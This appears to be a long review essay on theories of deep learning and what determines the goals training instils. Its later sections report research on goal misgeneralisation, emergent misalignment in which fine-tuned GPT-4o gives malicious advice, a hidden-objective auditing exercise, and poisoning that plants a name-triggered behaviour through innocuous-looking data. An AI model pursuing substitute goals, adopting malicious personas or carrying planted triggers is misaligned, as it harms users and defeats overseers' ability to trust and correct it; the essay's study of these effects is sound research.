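If researchers know how data affect a model's structure, they can work backwards from a desired structure to the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this first on the induction circuit. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then trained new models with those tokens weighted at 0, 1, 2 or 4 times the normal amount. Induction heads hardly formed when the weight was 0. They formed sooner than normal when it was 4, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

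The second experiment is more relevant to goals because it involves two rules that fit the training data equally well. Small networks learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets of each type. Only its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

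Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, and added more of them. All 100 networks trained with extra strings that were almost nested learned to count, and average accuracy on the missing strings fell from 31 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Adding strings with almost equal counts instead raised average accuracy to 50 per cent. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the researchers changed off-distribution behaviour without training the networks on any string that distinguished the rules.

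The second set of strings worked, but not in the way Wang and Murfet intended. They had designed it to make counting more complex. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and more for nesting than for counting. They suggest that the calculation holds only for very small changes to the data and that their changes were too large.

The largest model on which anyone appears to have measured susceptibilities is the 9-billion-parameter reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones, but they tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, in which people had preferred one answer to another, and trained the model again. The weight was negative for about 5 per cent of the pairs, so they swapped the preferred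 and rejected answers in those pairs.

Accuracy rose from 42 to 57 per cent on a test where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, but fell from 88 to 74 per cent where the right answer has those features, so the overall score barely changed. The score on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model from another family.

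The new weights had a serious side effect. Accuracy on the easy version of questions that a model should answer rather than refuse dropped from 96 to 52 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation with a further experiment. Being able to find the cause is an advantage of the method. But they chose the weights with the same benchmark they used to measure the main improvement. The method also relies on covariances and doesn't need λ, so its success provides little evidence about whether Watanabe's formula describes large networks.

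### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the space of settings, rather than by Bayesian learning. The n in Watanabe's formula counts data points, not training steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, still calls the connection with ordinary training conjectural. The term "phase transition" can obscure the difference between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. It has an exact meaning for Bayesian probabilities, but a reader of Timaeus's founding announcement complained that people often use it for any S-shaped loss curve.

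One reply is that gradient descent usually finds the solutions that Bayesian learning favours. Wang and Murfet cite some evidence for this, but describe it as a hypothesis, not a theorem. They regard their own experiments as further support, since interventions they designed from Bayesian averages worked on normally trained networks. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) instead treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as its own Bayesian model. That makes the measurements meaningful but doesn't explain why training moves from one neighbourhood to the next.

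The bracket networks give some reason for doubt. Under Watanabe's formula, the odds between two solutions with equal loss are n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference in their coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are 10,000 to 1. Yet both rules appeared among the networks trained on the original data. Either the two coefficients were very close or gradient descent did not produce the solutions at the odds the formula gives.

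### Estimates in large models

In February 2025, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles has since found problems with the estimates at that size. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They first switched off parts of the model to find a circuit that matches brackets. This gave them an independent standard for judging the geometric measurements.

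The usual random walk strayed far from the trained model, moving each weight by several times its typical size and changing the model's predictions. When the researchers pulled the walk back hard enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the pull. So they built a different procedure that accepts only weight settings that leave the predictions nearly unchanged.

With safeguards of this kind, the two methods partly agreed. Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 attention heads and other components by estimated λ and by how much removing each one changed the predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was just 0.16 on brackets in natural text, though the researchers had identified the circuit only on artificial strings.

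Two other findings make it less clear what the estimate measures. The first is that, within the region where predictions stay the same, almost all of the estimate came from the ordinary curvature of the loss, which researchers can calculate without singular learning theory. In one test, the correction for anything beyond curvature was typically about 0.03 per cent. The second finding is that the estimate kept rising in Pythia-1B as the walk's preference for low loss increased, when in theory it should settle at λ. Such a model may therefore have no single value independent of the researcher's settings. Ji and colleagues tested only one model on one task. Comparing rankings may also still be useful even if the absolute values are not.

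### Whether the theory explains generalisation

A network with more parameters than training examples could fit the examples in countless ways that fail on new data, yet it usually finds one that works. Some introductions to singular learning theory implied that it explains this. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that it doesn't, because a low λ need not mean a simple function. Joar Skalse's example was a polynomial with 15 parameters:

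f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ pass through the point (1, 1). Skalse said that x⁴ has the lower coefficient λ, because the parameters can vary in more ways without changing the function, so the learner would favour the less plausible curve. The details are doubtful, because each function imposes five conditions on the parameters, which by a simple count gives both a λ of 5/2. But Murfet, who was also unsure about the example, agreed that someone could build a model in which the simpler function has the higher λ, which is enough for Skalse's argument.

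In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet narrowed the disagreement by separating the question of how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks do so on real data. The theory comes close to answering the first. Under its assumptions, a Bayesian learner's expected extra error on new data is about λ/n, where λ is the model's effective complexity and n is the number of data points, so the error depends on effective complexity rather than the number of parameters. With λ = 50 and 43,000 data points, the extra error is about 0.001. Murfet accepted that the theory does not answer the second question and that some introductions to it could mislead readers. The theory does turn the second question into why networks trained on natural data have a low λ.

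Skalse called that real progress but thinks another explanation accounts for more. In networks, simple functions correspond to vastly more parameter settings than complicated ones, so even a random search among the settings that fit the data would probably find a simple function. One commenter suggested how the two explanations might fit together. If a small network generated the data, a larger network has spare neurons and can divide the work among them in many equivalent ways. This redundancy lowers λ, so simple data would lead to solutions with a low λ.

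They also disagreed about the theory's assumptions. Skalse thinks gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling closely enough, while Murfet thinks the difference matters more. Skalse worries more that the theorems hold in the limit of infinite data, where generalisation is not mysterious. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that in a network with very many parameters, the error from using the formula on a finite dataset could be enormous. Murfet replied that this is an empirical question, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well on small datasets in the toy model. Both expect the theory to be more useful for explaining sudden changes during training than for explaining generalisation.

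### From data to values

Singular learning theory is the most direct attempt in interpretability to explain the regularities with a theory. Most circuit researchers describe a mechanism once it exists, whereas Chen and colleagues derived which structures could form, how complex each would be, and the order in which they should appear. Newton's theory similarly derived the exponent in Kepler's third law. So far, this has worked only for a network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Nobody has used the formula to predict when a language model will acquire an ability.

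Its proponents are interested in the theory mainly because of what it might do for safety. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI to early steam engines, which engineers could not make safe until they had a science of how the engines worked. The argument for applying this to values has three steps:

1. Developers give a model its values indirectly, by choosing the data and feedback it trains on.
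2. The data shape the loss, and so determine which structures form inside the model.
3. Those structures determine what the model does off-distribution, where its values matter most.

If this is right, reliable control over values requires a theory of how data shape structure. The induction head experiments support the second step, and the bracket networks support the second and third on a very small scale. But Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and could measure trained networks that followed each one. Someone who wanted to steer a language model towards honesty and away from merely appearing honest would need a model of each kind and a way to tell which was which. The coefficient isn't enough to tell them apart, because two solutions with opposite goals could be equally complex.

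In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute founded a larger organisation, Resolution, and acknowledged this limit. They wrote that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, "but not the settings for those knobs". To find the settings, they look to other research, such as methods that help people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

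## The case that a theory of deep learning is emerging

Singular learning theory is one of several attempts to mathematically derive what happens in training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026 by fourteen researchers led by Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin, makes the fullest case that these attempts are beginning to form a theory. They call this theory learning mechanics because mechanics studies how forces move objects through space, and training moves a network through the space of possible parameters, with the slope of the loss as the force.

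Like the theory of gases, learning mechanics would mostly describe averages over many parameters and examples. Simon and colleagues want it to start from the rules of training, make numerical predictions that experiments can check, and explain a network's training, internal representations and performance together. They don't think anyone has such a theory yet. They concede that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error, and that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

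### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues group the evidence under five headings:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become easier to describe if one imagines them infinitely wide or deep.
3. Simple formulas relate some overall quantities, as in scaling laws.
4. Theorists can work out how some training settings, such as the learning rate, should change with other choices.
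5. Networks with different designs or training data often end up alike.

A very small example of the first has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. If it should learn to multiply by s, its loss is ½(s − ab)². When the weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, their product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Starting from u = 0.001, the network gets halfway to the answer in 3.5 units of time if s = 1, and in only 1.0 if s = 4. In both cases u barely moves at first and then rises quickly. Andrew Saxe and co-authors showed in 2014 that larger networks of this kind, given suitable data and starting values, behave like many such pairs learning separately. They learn the patterns in their data from strongest to weakest, each in a sudden step. More realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones. But the solvable networks only multiply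 their inputs by weights and add the results, so they can represent only straight-line relationships, however many layers they have.

The results under the fifth heading need a theory to explain them but don't provide one. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Vision and language models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, though this finding depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

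Scaling laws come under the third heading. No theory reliably predicts their exponents, but theorists have gone further beyond curve fitting with two other results, one about the curvature of the loss and one about the learning rate.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent can overshoot. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter x and equals ½ax², so that its slope is ax. The number a is the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes. One step with learning rate η gives

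x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

If a is less than 2/η, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a curvature of 20 as an example. With a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is −0.8, and x shrinks to about a tenth of its original size after ten steps. With a rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and x grows to about six times its original size over the same number of steps.

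The loss of a real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. Textbook theory implies that training works only while the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of many networks during training and found that it rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, it stopped at about 200. The networks then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss sometimes rose in the short run but kept falling in the long run. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

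Engineers could avoid this with smaller steps, but training would be very slow. In one standard image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping it below the threshold would require a learning rate below about 0.0009.

The network with two weights helps to explain why the swings don't keep growing. It fits its target perfectly whenever ab = s, and its curvature at such a point is a² + b². With s = 1, weights of 4 and 1/4 give a curvature of about 16, while two weights of 1 give a curvature of 2. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance between the weights, a² − b², by

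1 − η²(s − ab)²

With tiny steps, this factor is so close to 1 that the imbalance hardly changes during training. But when the network swings back and forth across its target, the error s − ab becomes large. The formula squares the error, so unless the swing is enormous, overshooting in either direction makes the weights more equal, which lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is below 2/η, the swings die away.

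Alex Damian and co-authors found a general version of this effect in 2023. They showed that swings along the sharpest direction push a network towards parameters with lower sharpness. Ordinary training tends to raise the sharpness, so the two tendencies balance when it is around 2/η.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) turned the explanation into numerical predictions. They averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains, which they call the central flow. This path runs downhill on the loss but never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The loss along the path falls steadily while the measured loss fluctuates, and it closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks. They also derived similar equations for two training methods that adjust their own step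 sizes.

Their derivation was informal, and others have since tightened and extended it. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a limit of gradient descent when the loss forms a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in real training the sharpness first overshoots that threshold and then swings back. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a model that reproduces those swings, though not perfectly. In November 2026, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* compared several such models on three types of network. The models that include the stabilising effect followed the true path orders of magnitude more closely than the one that omits it. The match became less steady once the curvature reached the threshold in a second direction.

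All this is much closer to Newton's work than a scaling law is, because the 2 in 2/η is derived rather than fitted. However, these results are for training on the entire dataset at every step, which developers almost never do. When each step uses a small batch of examples, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it. Theorists also can't explain why sharpness rises, except in simplified networks. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues did not know whether sharp solutions differ from flatter ones in any way that matters, and Simon and colleagues still list the connection between curvature and what a network learns as an open problem.

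### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Developers who can afford only one full-size run would like to find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it for that run, but with the usual set-up the best rate falls as networks get wider.

A rough calculation shows why. A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

h = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Suppose a neuron computes h, a weighted sum of n inputs that are each about 1 in size. Before training, the weights are random, so many of the terms cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Engineers allow for this by starting with weights of about 1/√n. A training step moves the weights in a coordinated way, so its effects on h mostly add up. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, so h changes by about ηn, where n is also the layer's width. With a learning rate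 of 0.001, that is 1 in a layer of width 1,000 but 10 in a layer of width 10,000, enough to overwhelm what the neuron was computing. Dividing the learning rate by ten when the layer is ten times wider keeps the change the same.

Maximal update parameterization, or µP, extends this reasoning to every layer. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × nᶜ

where developers find η₀ by experiment on a small model and the theory supplies c. In the calculation above, c is −1.

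The theory behind µP came from the study of infinitely wide networks, the second of the five lines of evidence. Early work scaled the output of a network of width n by 1/√n. In the infinite-width limit, each weight then moves so little that the network's features stay as they were at the random start, and training only changes how the network combines them. Theorists call this lazy training. Scaling the output by 1/n instead makes the weights move far enough for the network to learn new features. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that every scaling under which training neither stalls nor blows up leads to one of these two outcomes. Since real networks learn features, µP is the natural choice.

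In experiments by Yang and others, the best learning rate for language models fell as the models got wider under the usual scheme but stayed nearly constant under µP. Imbue, Simon's employer, said in its launch announcement for the paper by Simon and colleagues that developers now use µP to train production-scale language models. This successful prediction about new cases also saves money.

A theorem about infinite width doesn't guarantee that a rule will work at the widths people use. That depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as networks widen, which theorists only partly understand. Depth is harder. Theorists can scale each layer's contribution by 1/depth or 1/√depth, and the two choices lead to qualitatively different networks. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit is more important to study.

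### Physics, biology and psychology

Neither result concerns a model's goals. Simon and colleagues leave those to a psychology of deep learning, and compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. One reason for the division is that meaning is hard to put into equations. Nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs using the brightness of each pixel, which is why people train networks to do it.

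Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions, that particular parts of a network are responsible for them, that only a few matter for any given input, and that complex mechanisms are built from simpler ones. A theory of training might show when each assumption holds, which could help settle the dispute over neurons and sparse autoencoders. It could also explain why a mechanism forms, as the theory of evolution explains why animals have the organs they do.

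In return, theorists get puzzles from interpretability. They have already studied simplified versions of induction heads and of the networks that add numbers by representing them as angles. Simon and colleagues give no comparable example of anyone deriving a result about a model's goals from the mechanics of training. They hope that a mature theory will give safety work a rigorous foundation, mainly by supporting interpretability.

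### The reception

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a LessWrong post, Lawrence Chan calls the paper closer to a manifesto than to a neutral assessment. Chan is an AI alignment researcher formerly at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan thinks the paper makes a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that the theory will be broad or useful. So far, Chan says, people in the field have mostly used learning mechanics to produce more learning mechanics, deriving facts that experimenters already knew. Engineers told Chan that these theories had not helped them with large language models.

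Chan treats µP as the notable exception but points out that people can also derive such rules from experiments or simple toy models. The rough calculation above supports this, since it gives the main scaling in a few lines, but the theory was needed to show that the rule holds for a whole network and that only two limits are possible.

The complaint about known facts also partly applies to the work on curvature, because Cohen and colleagues found the threshold before anyone explained it. The central flow does predict the course of individual training runs, but researchers have to simulate it on the same network and data, so it is more useful for explaining a run than for replacing one.

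Chan also objects to the scope of the title. Learning mechanics doesn't aim to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned or to provide a way to audit it, so even if it succeeded completely, it would leave out much of what people want from a theory of deep learning.

A commenter on the review drew a different lesson from the lack of practical results. The commenter argued that because the theory of learning is now sophisticated but still explains little about the best language models, most of the complexity that matters must lie in the data. Knowledge of single neurons helps neuroscientists in a similar way, by showing how much of the brain's complexity must come from how neurons are organised. On this view, researchers need a theory of data, which might explain, for example, why writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. Nobody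 can yet work this out in a principled way from the loss on the three tasks alone.

In 2016, researchers found that networks could learn to match images with random labels. The same network, trained in the same way, can therefore do well on new examples or no better than chance, depending on whether the labels are real or random. A theory based only on the network would make the same prediction in both cases. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Chan describes this finding as the result that did most to end optimism about the older theory. Because it had already shown that data matter, Chan sees no reason to credit the next ten years of mathematics with that discovery. Chan also doubts that a theory of data would be any more useful. Data can't be the whole explanation in any case, since learning also depends on the system being trained.

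Simon and colleagues had already answered that we need both a theory of the structure of data and a theory of how networks learn it. That seems the most sensible position, and the work on scaling supports it. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated their scaling exponents from statistics of text, but they had to assume that networks can make full use of any correlations that stand out from the noise.

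Chan partly retracted this criticism within days. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026) says that Chan had seen µP as one brilliant person's achievement but had since learned that Yang built on years of earlier work on how signals pass through wide networks. That work amounts to a tradition that makes cumulative progress and has had predictions confirmed in practice. Chan still thinks it is far from established that any theory will explain why large networks do well on new data, why particular designs work or which features a network learns. When a reader remarked that µP didn't seem likely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, Chan agreed that µP by itself isn't relevant to safety.

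### The authors' answers to sceptics

Some sceptics say that if a theory of deep learning existed, people would have found it after decades of trying. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, and that theorists can now test ideas on real networks quickly. The field has also attracted more people, from a wider range of disciplines, and most major sciences took decades to develop. These points explain why past failure is weak evidence, but they would be equally true if no theory were possible.

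Others think language models are too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that such an explanation will take a long time, and in the near term they hope for "local theories" of parts of the system. One of these is µP, which an engineer can use to choose a learning rate without knowing how the finished model answers questions.

A third objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, and that human experts working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI alone. Chan finds this their weakest response, mainly because Chan disagrees about how useful the existing work is. Simon and colleagues also argue that to oversee AI systems, people need a theory they can understand, which would be true even if an AI discovered the theory.

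### Whether the evidence supports the title

The title predicts that a theory will come and that it will be a theory of deep learning. The edge of stability is the best evidence for the first part. In 2021 it was an unexplained regularity that contradicted the textbooks. About three years later, theorists could explain why the sharpness stops at the threshold and predict the average path of a run. By comparison, Newton explained Kepler's third law 68 years after it was published. The edge of stability shows that at least one regularity in deep learning could be explained, which makes it more plausible that others can be too.

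The evidence for the second part is thinner. Simon and colleagues ask for a single picture of training, representations and performance, but they have a collection of partial theories with different assumptions. They also admit that most overall quantities don't follow a simple general law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right variable, so a list of the ones that do is a poor guide to how much of deep learning such laws will eventually cover. The selection also isn't independent, because Cohen, who led the work on curvature, and Michaud, who led the work on quanta, co-wrote the paper.

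The commenter who wanted a theory of data also made a comparison with materials, which suggests a limit on what a successful theory might predict. Almost any gas obeys the same simple laws, but how much stress a piece of metal can take before it breaks may depend on tiny flaws in that particular piece. Nobody knows which a model's goals resemble. If goals are more like the metal's strength, people will have to inspect each model individually, even with an excellent theory of how networks learn on average.

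## What is known about the goals training instils

Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it, but nobody has a comparable formula for predicting its goals. Critics argue that scaling laws can't supply one, because models with different goals can behave alike on the training data and so have the same loss. The same argument applies to reward in reinforcement learning.

### The coin at the end of the level

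Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a video game called CoinRun. The agent, a neural network that controls the player, starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

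Langosco and colleagues describe a failure they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent whose reward was correct throughout training keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any attempt to reach the coin.

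The agents might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right, since both fitted the training levels. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agents ran on through it in all 114 trials. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on the estimate. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose the agents' actions.

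Agents in a maze game learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The intended goal was ambiguous, because the training levels were consistent with the designer wanting either yellow things or lines.

The CoinRun agents did much better when training was more varied, with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it 55 per cent of the time, it loses only about 0.9 per cent of the total reward by ignoring the coin in those levels. This difference was enough to change what the agents learned, though it is too small to be detected with most fitted scaling laws.

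*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in the maze, agents trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner kept heading for that corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. So the amount of variety agents need differs between games, and the researchers found it by experiment.

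### What a law of goals would have to predict

The argument about loss is sound, but it applies only to laws about loss. When several goals fit equally well, something else in training must determine which one an agent learns. The outcome can be consistent, as in CoinRun, where agents with different random starting values learned the same substitute goal. But in Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets, networks trained on the same data learned different rules.

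A law of goals would take as inputs the starting network, the training data or environments, the rewards and the learning algorithm. Its output would be a probability for each goal that fits the training:

P(goal | starting network, data, rewards, algorithm)

To be useful, a theory of the goals training instils would have to predict which goal a model has learned before anyone sees the model in a situation where the possible goals conflict. For the game CoinRun, it would have to predict that agents learn to move right when the coin is always at the end of the level, and how large a share of training levels must have the coin elsewhere before agents learn to pursue the coin instead. For a chatbot whose training rewarded both honesty and users' approval, it would have to predict how often the chatbot lies when only a lie would please the user.

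Langosco and colleagues suggest what such a law might contain. They expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier than the intended goal because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were carrying.

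Other researchers had anticipated this kind of failure and had already proposed the maze with the cheese and the game with the keys to demonstrate it. But nobody had calculated that agents would prefer colour to shape 89 per cent of the time. "Easier to learn" is also hard to use for forecasting unless someone can measure it before training.

A law of goals would also have to recognise models that have no goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test for this, which compares two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of situations and actions:

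p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), over fixed rules of behaviour d

Each η is the researcher's prior probability for a goal or rule. If the reward is low but p_agent is larger than p_device, the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, one path led efficiently to the square where the goal used to be. For that path, −log p was 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device, which makes an agent about 8 million times as likely as a device. For a path that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which favours a device.

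The test diagnoses a goal from behaviour after training. It also requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and the researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also generalise in surprising ways from fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the fine-tuning data presented the insecure code as educational.

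Other researchers have confirmed the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code raised its score for deception by 23 percentage points and its score on a general test of misalignment by 13. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning made models less aligned in all four families tested. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. In its own experiments, on models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, those that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more. The correlation was −0.60, so initial alignment accounts for about a third of the variation.

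In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause. They first showed that the misalignment did not depend on training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every set made it broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that the model may already contain a representation of broad misalignment that training can easily strengthen.

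To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 candidates, mostly on the size of the increase.
2. They added each candidate to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.
3. They subtracted these ten features from fine-tuned models to see whether the misalignment fell.

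The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other features responded to sarcasm. The reasoning models trained on wrong answers sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or a similar character.

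Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also takes on those characters' other habits.

A simple calculation shows why this can happen quickly. Suppose a model starts with a 99 per cent weight on a helpful character, who gives bad advice 1 per cent of the time, and a 1 per cent weight on a malicious one, who gives it 90 per cent of the time. If the model updated these weights by the rules of probability, one piece of bad advice would raise the weight on the malicious character to 48 per cent, and a second would raise it to 99 per cent. Fine-tuning doesn't literally work this way, but the same reasoning suggests why educational examples were harmless. A helpful teacher would also write insecure code for a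 lesson, so such examples are not evidence of malice.

All of this explains a result that was already known, but Wang and colleagues came closer to a forecast when they mixed good and bad data. Clear misalignment appeared only when 75 per cent of the code examples, or 25 per cent of the health examples, were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, when the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The feature's activity could provide an early warning, but measuring it requires training a model first, and it doesn't show what share of bad data will cause misbehaviour to begin.

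Fine-tuning the misaligned model on only about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), however, reports that a misaligned GPT-4o still gave some misaligned answers after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It gave almost none on the standard test, but when the instructions resembled those for a coding task, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Two models could therefore look the same on the standard test and behave differently elsewhere, just as two CoinRun agents could score the same until someone moved the coin.

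These experiments mostly measure what a model writes in reply to a question. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o sound like a comically evil villain, but sounding like a villain is weaker evidence of a goal than persistently working towards an outcome. Betley's result does show that narrow training can have broad effects, and anyone who proposes a law of how training instils goals will have to account for it.

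### Forecasts from data and a planted objective

In 2025 researchers also introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice. A trait's direction can be calculated as the model's average activations when it shows the trait minus its average activations when it doesn't. The researchers then used these directions to predict from a dataset how fine-tuning on it would shift a model's character. A law of goals would have to make such predictions before training, so this work is closer to one than the explanation of emergent misalignment is.

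Such a forecast works best if a direction keeps its meaning as training proceeds. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the directions form early in pre-training and keep changing before they stabilise, but the early versions can still steer the finished model. Later training mostly changes how strongly the model expresses each trait, and it suppresses unwanted traits mainly in a stage where the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already has.

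The forecasts still cover only traits that a researcher has named in advance. A model's traits also may not match its goals. It could pursue a harmful objective in polite, cautious language, and its activations might then show little sign of malice.

In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, one team gave a model a hidden objective and several other teams found it. The first team could check the others' answers, which nobody can do for a model whose goals arose by accident. People who take part in an exercise like this also have good reason to think there is something to find. They start from a finished model, so their success shows that people can sometimes detect a goal, but not that they can predict one from the training.

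### Harmless data that become harmful together

A model's character is hard to predict from its training data partly because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

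But when the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it mentioned another name. A copy trained only on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the longer training doesn't explain the difference.

The effect also occurs with data that people can read. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer Michael with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. It then responded in a 19th-century style 8 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of the time when they added modern bird names in answer to other people.

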